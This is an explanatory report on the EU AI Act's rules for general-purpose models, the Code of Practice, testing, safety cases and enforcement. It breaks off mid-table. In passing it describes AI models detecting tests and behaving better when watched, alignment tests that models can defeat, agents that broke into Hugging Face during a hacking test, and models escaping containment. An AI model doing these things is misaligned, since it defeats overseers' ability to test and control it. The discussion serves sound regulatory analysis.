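# Can EU regulation require effective safety measures for advanced AI?

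## What does EU law require of advanced AI?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024. Most of the Act concerns products and services that use AI, such as hiring software or medical devices. Chapter V, a short part of the Act, covers the large models on which many of those products run, and includes the rules for the most capable models.

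The AI Act is a regulation, the strongest form of EU law. Its closing formula, which activeMind.legal's *Article 113* reproduces, makes it "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". Member states therefore don't have to write it into their own law, as they must with a directive, which sets a goal. Companies in Paris and Warsaw face the same text. So does a company in California that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, because Article 2 applies the Act to developers wherever they are established.

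Safety is one of several aims of the EU AI Act. Article 1 of the adopted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), first lists the functioning of the internal market and the uptake of trustworthy AI, then the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and then support for innovation.

### AI systems and AI models

The Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a working application, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own applications.

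The AI Act's rules for systems depend on how they are used. The law sorts systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. The top level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The second covers high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can have a loan. Makers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties in this part of the Act. Chatbots and deepfakes fall under lighter transparency rules, and makers of most other software, such as spam filters, have almost no duties.

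The rules for models depend on capability. The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the July 2026 version, sets out the basic duties of every developer of a general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer who releases a model openly under a free licence, including its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), is exempt from the first two duties. This exemption does not apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's strictest class.

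The AI Act applies the label "high-risk" to uses of AI and "systemic risk" to models, based on what the models can do. If one company builds a spam filter and another builds a hiring tool on the same language model, the hiring tool is high-risk and the spam filter is not, but the model has the same legal status in both cases. A hiring tool that discriminates can do serious damage without posing any systemic risk in the Act's sense, and a model that could help someone build a biological weapon may never appear in a high-risk product. In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules through an amending regulation known as the Omnibus, but the model rules stayed on schedule.

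The Commission's 2021 proposal covered high-risk systems but had nothing on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the legislative work, and the negotiators added the rules on models afterwards. European Sources Online, a guide to EU documents, dates their informal agreement to 9 December 2023. The late addition may help to explain why the duties for the most capable models take up only a few lines, while those for high-risk systems fill many articles.

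### Systemic risk and the four duties of Article 55

Article 3(65), which the European Commission's *Article 3* sets out among the Act's definitions, gives "systemic risk" a narrower meaning than the everyday phrase. A risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
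- It can spread at scale along the value chain, that is, from the model into the many products that other companies build on it.

Much depends on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever the best models improve, and it contains no fixed level of danger, such as the ability to design a pathogen. To make it workable, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate models. The Omnibus did not change the definition of systemic risk. Its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, amends Article 3 only on safety components and company size.

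The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names several dangers: cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. Most of these are the catastrophic risks that AI safety researchers worry about, so the law's concept of risk overlaps a good deal with theirs.

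A developer whose model carries systemic risk has four further duties under Article 55(1):

1. **Evaluate the model.** The developer must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things.
2. **Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.** This covers the sources of the risks as well, whether they lie in the development of the model, its placing on the market or its use.
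3. **Report serious incidents.** The developer must track and document them, and must report them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay".
4. **Secure the model.** The developer must give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity.

These duties are broad and leave the hardest decisions open. Article 55 obliges a developer to mitigate systemic risks but sets no level at which the remaining risk becomes acceptable. Terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art" have no numerical definition. Two developers could find the same dangerous capability in their models, adopt very different safeguards, and both claim in good faith to have complied. Under Chapter V, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for the strictest class, or of learning that it will, but does not need a licence to release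 the model.

The duty to report serious incidents does not obviously cover near misses, because Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If staff stopped a model from breaking out of its test environment, the event could be highly informative about the risk and still have none of these results.

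General wording is useful in a field that changes every few months, since a detailed technical rule from 2023 would already be out of date. But it means somebody else has to supply the detail.

### The legal status of the Code of Practice

For now, most of the detail comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with input from developers, civil society and others. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its Safety and Security chapter describes how a developer can fulfil the duties of Article 55. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

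Papers on the AI Act sometimes claim that a developer who follows the Code enjoys a legal presumption of compliance. The Act does not support this. Article 53(4), on the basic duties, and Article 55(2), on the duties for models with systemic risk, have nearly the same wording, and both distinguish three routes:

| What the developer does | Legal effect |
| --- | --- |
| Follows a code of practice | May rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, until a harmonised standard is published |
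| Complies with a European harmonised standard | The law presumes that the developer complies, as far as the standard covers the duty |
| Does neither | Must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses |

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a developer meets the standard, the authority presumes that the developer has obeyed the law and needs reasons to conclude otherwise. Following the Code gives the developer only evidence of compliance, perhaps very good evidence, and the Commission can still examine the individual case and decide that the developer has not complied. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet, so no developer of such a model can claim the presumption.

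Signing the Code does not create a presumption of compliance, which is mostly good for safety. Developers are still judged against Article 55. If signing did create a presumption, a weakness in the Code would become a weakness in the law, and the Commission would find it hard to object to a developer that had fully followed an inadequate measure. Article 55 also applies to developers that refuse to sign. They have to make their own case for compliance, which could take more work than signing.

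### The AI Office and the Scientific Panel

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. Article 3(47) of the AI Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the AI Office in the Act as a reference to the Commission. The institution that supervises advanced AI therefore also proposes EU laws and negotiates the EU's trade agreements.

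National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, while the AI Office supervises the models. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus extended the Office's supervision to systems whose developer also made the underlying model and to those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Office can now examine both a company's model and the chatbot the company builds on it, which makes sense because a developer can place safeguards in either.

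In June 2026, two months before enforcement began, the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to support this work (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members serve renewable 24-month terms, and no more than three may be nationals of the same country, according to the Commission's page about the panel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and specialists in cyber offence, model evaluation and the measurement of computing power. Most members work at universities.

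The panel advises the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate models, and it can warn the Office about systemic risks. If the warning is a "qualified alert", the Commission may designate the model as one with systemic risk. The panel cannot order a developer to do anything. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. These subjects have little to do with the consumer products that the Commission had in mind in 2021.

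### Timetable

The Act takes effect in stages. The dates below follow the amended law. They come from the National Law Review's summary for companies and from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the articles on models.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
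| 2 August 2025 | The duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

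Developers had legal duties for a year before the Commission could fine them for non-compliance. Older models get more time, so a developer who released one in 2024 has until August 2027 to make it comply, while a model released in September 2025 had to comply from the start.

### When is a safety requirement effective?

A developer can obey a law that does nothing for safety. It can also break one, for instance by filing a document late, without putting anybody in danger. Compliance is therefore a poor measure of whether regulation works. A safety requirement is effective if it meets five conditions:

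1. It reaches the models that are dangerous.
2. It demands something that lowers the risk.
3. Someone other than the developer can verify that the developer has done it.
4. The authorities enforce it when the developer has not.
5. It does not cause more risk than it removes.

The duty to secure the model should lower risk by making theft harder, since anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. But this works only if the duty covers the models worth stealing. Outsiders must also be able to check that the protection exists, and a written security policy is weak evidence of that. If the protection is poor, the Commission must be willing to require fixes, even from a large foreign company. The effort should also not displace work that would have prevented more harm.

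Most of these conditions can be met to different degrees. A rule may still influence a conscientious developer even if nobody can verify compliance, and an authority that rarely acts may still deter violations. But meeting one condition well cannot make up for failing another completely. For example, excellent tests don't protect anyone if they are run on the wrong models.

Side effects need separate attention because stricter enforcement can make them worse, for example by pulling more safety researchers into paperwork or moving more risky work to places where no regulator can see it. Each effect should be compared with what developers would have done without the law, since some would have tested and secured their models anyway.

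## Which legal requirements could make advanced AI safer?

A legal requirement can lower risk only if it changes what somebody does. For example, a developer may repair a fault it would otherwise have ignored, or an authority may stop a release in time. Lawmakers could place three kinds of requirements on developers. Duties to inform make developers share what they know about their models. Conditions on conduct make them test a model, protect it or limit its use. Duties to obtain permission forbid them to go ahead until an authority agrees.

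The families differ mainly in who has to act. Incident reporting relies on the authority to recognise the danger and respond, whereas a permission requirement makes the developer convince the authority before going ahead. If permission is required, a slow or understaffed authority delays the model instead of letting it through. Liability is another possible route, but it works through the courts and mostly after damage has occurred.

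### Duties to inform

Incident reports let companies learn from one another's failures. If a model escapes its test environment at one company, other companies may have the same weakness, and an early report gives them time to fix it. The regulator also needs a way to discover unreported incidents, because otherwise it can't tell whether a developer that reports nothing had no incidents or hid them.

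Inspectors could check a company's incident reports against reliable records of what its models did. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published safety guidelines for training in September 2026. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of what its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) do in training, tests and internal use. But a company that monitors its models poorly will miss incidents and so report very few, even if it is honest, and fining companies for every report would give them a reason to monitor poorly.

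A published safety framework commits the developer to safety measures in advance. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes four usual parts: the capabilities that would call for extra safety measures, a promise to test for those capabilities, the measures themselves, and a promise to pause if the developer cannot put them in place. Such promises are easier to make before customers are waiting for the model. Publication lets staff, journalists and rivals point out when the developer breaks them.

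The difficulty is that the developer writes the promises and can rewrite them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared three companies' policies in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the policies set conditions for halting development but also allowed updates as the companies learn more, and an update can weaken a promise as easily as strengthen it. The regulator also needs to know which document the staff work from. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice, but its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages the most serious risks.

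Even a faithful framework may leave out the decisions that matter most. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers make many value judgements during testing, such as when to stop, and present them as technical details. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where these judgements arise. Developers would have to say what they decided at each point and why, so that outsiders could compare how companies handled the same choice.

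Whistleblower protection can help a regulator learn about safety problems that a company does not disclose. Sometimes only a few employees know that a manager cut a test short or overruled a warning. If they can report this without losing their jobs, the regulator finds out, and managers who expect such reports may behave better. The regulator needs a confidential channel, staff who understand technical complaints, and the power to obtain documents that confirm or refute them. Protection fails if employees still expect a complaint to end their careers in a small industry. It also fails if it covers only breaches of the law, because an employee may see something dangerous that no rule forbids.

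Information can also help lawmakers decide what to regulate. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei says this is why Anthropic, the AI company he runs, first concentrated on transparency laws. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, and that detailed legislation might well have missed the worst of them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding tests. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cybersecurity abilities he thinks could threaten the financial sector and critical infrastructure.

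### Conditions on conduct

Capability tests are meant to show whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network or guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. They make people safer only if someone acts on the result, such as by strengthening a safeguard or delaying a release.

Risk tiers link test results to specific precautions. Microbiologists have long used a similar system. US laboratory guidance sets biosafety levels for biological agents, each with its own precautions, including where to put handwashing sinks. Schuett and colleagues note that Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on these. Tiers direct effort to the models that need it. They also set the consequences of a bad test result in advance, which makes it harder for a developer to explain the result away.

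The comparison with microbiology is limited because a laboratory usually knows which germ it is handling, while an AI developer has to run tests to discover what its model can do. According to Schuett and colleagues, experts also disagree widely on which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities. To verify compliance, a regulator has to know whether the developer put the model in the right tier and whether the safeguard works against a determined user. The regulator can use a checklist to confirm that a filter for dangerous requests exists, but someone has to try to get past the filter to find out whether it works.

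Security for model weights stops thieves from getting around the other safeguards and gaining the model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost of training. Regulators can check security fairly directly by asking for an attempted break-in. Amodei wants developers to carry out regular penetration tests, in which friendly attackers try to break in, and to work with governments against the most capable attackers. Protection that stops criminals may not stop a foreign intelligence service or a bribed employee. Security also doesn't help once a developer has published the weights.

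External evaluation addresses a conflict of interest, because a developer that tests its own model has a financial stake in the result. In a survey that Schuett and colleagues cite, 98% of 51 experts agreed that developers should commission external red teams, people who attack a model to find its faults, before deploying powerful models. The respondents all worked on AI safety or governance, so their agreement is not evidence of what people outside those fields think. A developer can make external testing ineffective by giving the testers only a few days with a finished model, or by choosing testers who hope for another contract. The regulator therefore has to check how much access the testers had, who selected them and whether they were free to report what they found.

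Several proposals from 2026 would place evaluators inside AI companies. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators, and Martino Lena reports that Hungary proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. Schuett and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Someone who spends months on site can see training runs that never lead to a product, ask the engineers questions and notice when a planned test is dropped. This could fill a gap that Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in current law. In *Regulating AI Agents*, they argue that intermittent oversight doesn't give regulators the tools to supervise agents, whose behaviour can change over long tasks.

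Embedded evaluators could come to share the outlook of the people they work with, or hope to join them. The company can also end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic withheld early access to its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, a few days before Amodei's commitment. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but Anthropic made them at its own discretion. A law could give evaluators a right of entry and a duty to report to the authority, so that a company couldn't end their access when it was in difficulty.

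### How much is a test worth?

Suppose developers produce 100 models, ten of which are dangerous, and the law requires each model to pass a test before it can be sold. The test clears 81 of the 90 safe models, or 90%. The benefit to buyers depends on how many of the dangerous models it catches.

| Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Share of passing models that are dangerous |
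| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No test | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 70% | 3 | 84 | 3.6% |
| 30% | 7 | 88 | 8.0% |
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 10% |
| None | 10 | 91 | 11% |

Suppose a share *p* of models is dangerous, and the test catches a share *c* of the dangerous models and clears a share *s* of the safe ones. The dangerous share of the models that pass is then *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*s*].

Developers obey the same law in every row with a test. If the test catches 70% of dangerous models, the law removes most of the danger. At 30%, it removes little. At 10%, safe and dangerous models fail equally often, so passing tells us nothing about whether a model is safe, and the law only holds back ten models at random. If dangerous models always pass while some safe ones fail, a model that passes is slightly more likely to be dangerous than an untested one.

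The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real catch rate. To measure it, testers would need models they already knew to be dangerous. They could hide a dangerous ability in a model and ask a second team to find it, but abilities that arise naturally may be harder or easier to find than planted ones.

Tests can miss a dangerous ability because a model may fail a task when asked a plain question but succeed with better instructions, software tools or some extra training. Testers call bringing out such abilities "elicitation". Schuett and colleagues describe model evaluation in general as more art than science. The best elicitation techniques differ from model to model, and the developer's own staff usually know them best. An outside tester with little time may therefore report that an ability is absent when it is only hard to elicit.

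A model may also recognise the test. Bu reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking "meta-gaming", in which a model works out that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. This is evidence that a leading developer takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs or how many dangerous models pass tests because of it. Volkswagen's engineers similarly wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced exhaust gases only during them, so the company's diesel cars passed but still polluted on the road. People planned that deception, and investigators could find the software, whereas a language model could learn to behave this way in training without anyone at the company intending it.

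One way to catch such behaviour is to read the reasoning that a model writes down while it works. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes this monitoring as harder and less reliable than before. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend, as the main safeguard. Safety therefore depends more on alignment tests, the tests a model could most easily defeat by behaving well when it knows it is being watched.

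How testers score an ambiguous result also affects the catch rate. Astra sometimes refuses a dangerous task in a capability test, which may mean that it can't do the task or that it won't. Martino Lena reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could do the task. This produces more false alarms and fewer misses. Suppose the same choice raised the share of dangerous models that the imaginary test catches from 70% to 80%, and lowered the share of safe models it clears from 90% to 80%. The dangerous share among passing models would fall from 3.6% to 2.7%, but twice as many safe models would fail, 18 instead of nine. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the danger is, and the public should judge that as much as the company.

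A good test can become less effective if developers are allowed to retake it. Suppose a developer whose model fails can change it without removing the danger, then try again with the same chance of passing. If the test catches 70% of dangerous models, three of the ten dangerous models pass at the first attempt and about two more at the second. The share of passing models that are dangerous rises from 3.6% to 5.4%. A law that requires a test but doesn't address failed attempts would allow this, so the regulator should see every attempt.

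A duty to test therefore improves safety only to the extent that the tests can detect dangerous abilities. Lawmakers can make the duty more useful by asking for evidence that the testers would have found such an ability if it existed, for instance from trials on models with deliberately hidden abilities. They can also require some safeguards for models that pass, because a few dangerous models will pass.

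### Duties to obtain permission

A licence lets a company train or sell advanced models, and depends on the company's security, staff and procedures. An approval covers one model. Lawmakers could require either before training, before release or at both points. Requiring permission mainly shifts the burden of proof to the developer, because a regulator with doubts can withhold it. If the law only sets conditions on conduct, the regulator has to show that the developer fell short.

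The developer could make its argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as release, so that a developer would have to explain why a model is safe enough to train.

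In a simple safety case, a developer might claim that a model will not help anyone build a biological weapon because it lacks the necessary knowledge. The developer would support this with a capability test and a reason to believe that the model performed as well as it could. If the developer has no such reason, a reader can see that gap in the argument, which a test score alone would not reveal. But the reader needs enough skill to find it, because a weak step can be easy to miss in a long, polished document. A regulator who sees only the developer's evidence may also never learn which tests the developer left out.

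Developers themselves have moved towards this idea. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results.) The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

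In the procedure Bu describes, the documentation has to cover the model's alignment training, its containment and the monitoring of the training run. A colleague then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. The company should also have a plan to pause all training that relied on the safety case if new information, such as a newly discovered security vulnerability, undermines it.

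OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews at each step from research to internal use to release, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back for more safety work. The process is serious on paper, and holding back a flagship model is costly. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and may face pressure from investors, and the company can change the procedure at any time. A law could require OpenAI to keep dissenting reports and give one of the vetoes to a public authority.

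A shared duty would also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage, because a company that stops alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI has asked for common thresholds that no laboratory may cross until it has shown adequate safeguards. The proposal's value depends on where the first threshold lies and how a developer would pass the check, but according to the summary, it leaves both open.

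When developers must get permission also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent this. Approval before training would come early enough, but the model can't be tested before it exists, so the authority would have to judge the developer's plans and containment measures instead.

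Drug approval is the best-known precedent. The title of Carpenter and Ezell's "An FDA for AI?" refers to the US Food and Drug Administration, and *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites that paper, calls for serious consideration of approval regulation for frontier AI. The comparison holds in one important respect, because drug approval produces evidence that would not otherwise exist. Drug companies pay for large trials because they cannot sell a drug without them.

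The comparison with drugs is weaker in other respects. A drug trial can count side effects in a sample of patients, but nobody can measure the rate of AI catastrophes by letting some happen. A developer can retrain a model after approval and customers can connect it to new tools, whereas a pill stays the same. An AI agent can attack a company while the agent is still being tested, but an untested drug in storage harms no one. A model may also behave better because it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. Amodei says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulator, while AI developers release new models every few months.

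Amodei prefers the comparison with aircraft. He proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block or reverse a release. He would limit this power to the four risks and add protection against political favouritism, because officials could otherwise use it against companies the government dislikes. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, could afford such tests more easily than a small competitor. That is a reason to examine the details of the proposal, but not to dismiss it. Aircraft certification also depends on a good understanding of why aircraft fail, and AI developers do not yet understand their models that well.

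Requiring approval is thus the most powerful requirement and the most demanding for the state. *Certified Safe* lists several steps that governments should take before they require approval for frontier models. An authority that can't tell a good safety case from a bad one will delay every model and still certify dangerous ones.

### Detailed rules or broad principles?

Lawmakers also have to decide how specific each requirement should be. A rule prescribes or forbids specific behaviour, such as by banning driving faster than 70 miles per hour. A principle sets a goal, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves drivers to work out what that means. In AI regulation, "test every model for dangerous capabilities with this protocol" would be a rule, and "keep risks at an acceptable level" would be a principle.

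Specific rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to check whether the company followed them. But they go out of date, and they encourage companies to follow the wording while missing the purpose, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. Broad principles last longer and let companies adopt better methods. They are harder to enforce, because the regulator has to argue each case, often against a company that knows far more about the subject.

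Schuett and colleagues treat the choice as a matter of degree and make it separately for each requirement. Their judgements on four of them show the reasoning:

| Requirement | How specific for now | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting to authorities | Quite specific | The useful categories of information are fairly clear, and companies have reasons to withhold them |
| Safety frameworks | Abstract | The risks are changing, and experts disagree on adequate safeguards |
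| Capability tests | Abstract | The methods are immature and differ between models |
| Checks on training data | Abstract | Nobody yet knows the full range of risks that a dataset can create |

For the whole regime, they recommend starting mostly with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, quickly building the regulator's expertise, and adding more rules as good practice becomes established. This advice rests on their stated assumptions that developers' interests diverge from the public's, that developers are nevertheless best placed to invent safety measures, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at designing them.

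The assumption about regulators matters most. Finding a flaw in someone else's safety case is easier than writing the perfect rule, but only for a person who understands the subject. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents effectively takes deep technical expertise that governments currently struggle to provide. Without that expertise, a principle turns into self-regulation, because the developer decides what "acceptable" means and nobody can contradict it. A crude rule might then be safer, since even a weak regulator can enforce it.

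American nuclear regulation moved from detailed rules towards principles, the opposite of what Schuett and colleagues recommend. The shift began in the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. But the early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies they supervise, and would have to learn from them without adopting their point of view.

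Some practices have become specific enough for rules since 2024. OpenAI now holds that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. Bu reports that its guidelines also require a training run to stop automatically if nobody answers a priority safety alarm in time. An inspector could check either practice without deciding whether the model is safe. Neither could replace the broader duty to control the risk, though. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing, the isolation of a model from other computers, as its only means of containment, yet a detailed rule written the year before might have required little else.

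## What does the Code of Practice make developers do?

Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not explain how. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice provides a method. A signatory (a developer that has signed the chapter) writes down in advance how it will judge severe risks and tests each model against that plan. It releases the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, and it sends its reasoning to the AI Office. The chapter divides this work into ten commitments, each with more specific "measures". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition, contains the full text and a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, who now sits on the Scientific Panel.

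### Planning and identifying risks

Commitment 1 requires a developer that signs the Code to adopt a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's risk tiers, the safeguards each tier requires, and the points in training when staff will run quick tests. It must also estimate when one of the developer's models will exceed the highest tier its models have reached so far. This forecast gives the AI Office some warning and gives the developer a reason to start early on safeguards that take a long time to build.

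The developer must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the framework no longer works. Each new version needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. A developer can still weaken an earlier promise, but it must give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of approving it.

Commitment 2 covers the identification of risks. Every signatory must assess four risks, which Appendix 1.4 specifies:

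- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model could make an attack or accident easier to cause, or more damaging.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

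When the Code appeared, no company's framework comprehensively addressed all four risks, according to Henry Papadatos in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Meta's framework left out loss of control, and Anthropic's left out manipulation.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy and the concentration of power. A developer may drop one of these if it concludes that it is not a systemic risk of its model, but it can't drop the four specified risks. This difference explains a disagreement about fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the Code's specified risks for hardly mentioning them, while in *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation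 that took part in the consultations, welcomes their inclusion in the wider search. Both descriptions are accurate, but a developer has more room to set aside a risk to privacy than a risk of cyberattacks.

### Testing the model and deciding whether to proceed

Commitment 3 requires developers to analyse each risk. They gather background information, test the model, work out how its abilities could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. After release, they monitor the model.

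Appendix 3 sets standards for the tests. Testers must work at least as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as would the criminals or other attackers they have in mind. They must also use methods that reduce the chance of a model hiding what it can do. The developer must give them adequate access, including access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The appendix suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. These standards apply to both external evaluators and the developer's own staff. They rule out a token two-day test, although the developer still decides what access is adequate in each case.

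Papadatos regards estimating risk as a major advance, because companies usually only compared test scores with a capability threshold. Risk also depends on who wants to use a capability and what stands in their way. But the chapter lets developers express the estimate in words, such as "moderate". Experts would struggle to show that "moderate" was wrong, whereas they could dispute a figure such as a 2% yearly chance of a major attack.

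As part of monitoring after release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as they follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Researchers who do not depend on the developer for a contract could therefore find problems that the first tests missed.

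Under Commitment 4, the developer may proceed only if the analysis shows that the risks are acceptable by its own criteria. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

### Safety and security measures

Under Commitment 5, the developer chooses safety mitigations. The chapter's examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first. None of these is compulsory, but the mitigations must be appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". A filter that users can easily get around does little to meet this requirement.

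This leaves developers with little guidance on loss of control. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Code does not discuss emergency stops for models or procedures for overseeing agents. The security appendix does list sandboxes as a way to stop a model from copying itself to another computer.

Commitment 6, on security, is much more concrete. The developer must define which attackers it wants to keep out. At a minimum, these include insiders, which can include AI models, and outsiders roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and a major cyberattack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. The chapter does not name foreign intelligence services, but it requires protection against "other expected threat actors", and a company with one of the world's most capable models should probably expect attacks from those services.

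Appendix 4 lists the protections, which include a register of every device that stores the model's weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff, and frequent authorized attempts to break in. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

### Reports, responsibilities and records

Commitment 7 requires developers to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include the results of each relevant test, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The Office may be able to tell from these samples whether a model really failed a task or the testers' software crashed. The report resembles the safety case that some experts want developers to submit for approval, but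 the AI Office does not have to approve it before the model is released.

The developer must update the report when something seriously undermines the report's justification. For its most capable models, the developer must also provide an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

Commitment 8 requires the developer to assign responsibility for systemic risks at every level of the company and provide enough staff, money and computing power to manage them. One way to comply is to have a senior executive who does not also run research or products monitor risk management. An executive responsible for meeting a release date has a reason to judge the risk acceptable. The chapter also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as not retaliating against staff who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

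Under Commitment 9, signatories report serious incidents. The deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Incident | First report due |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
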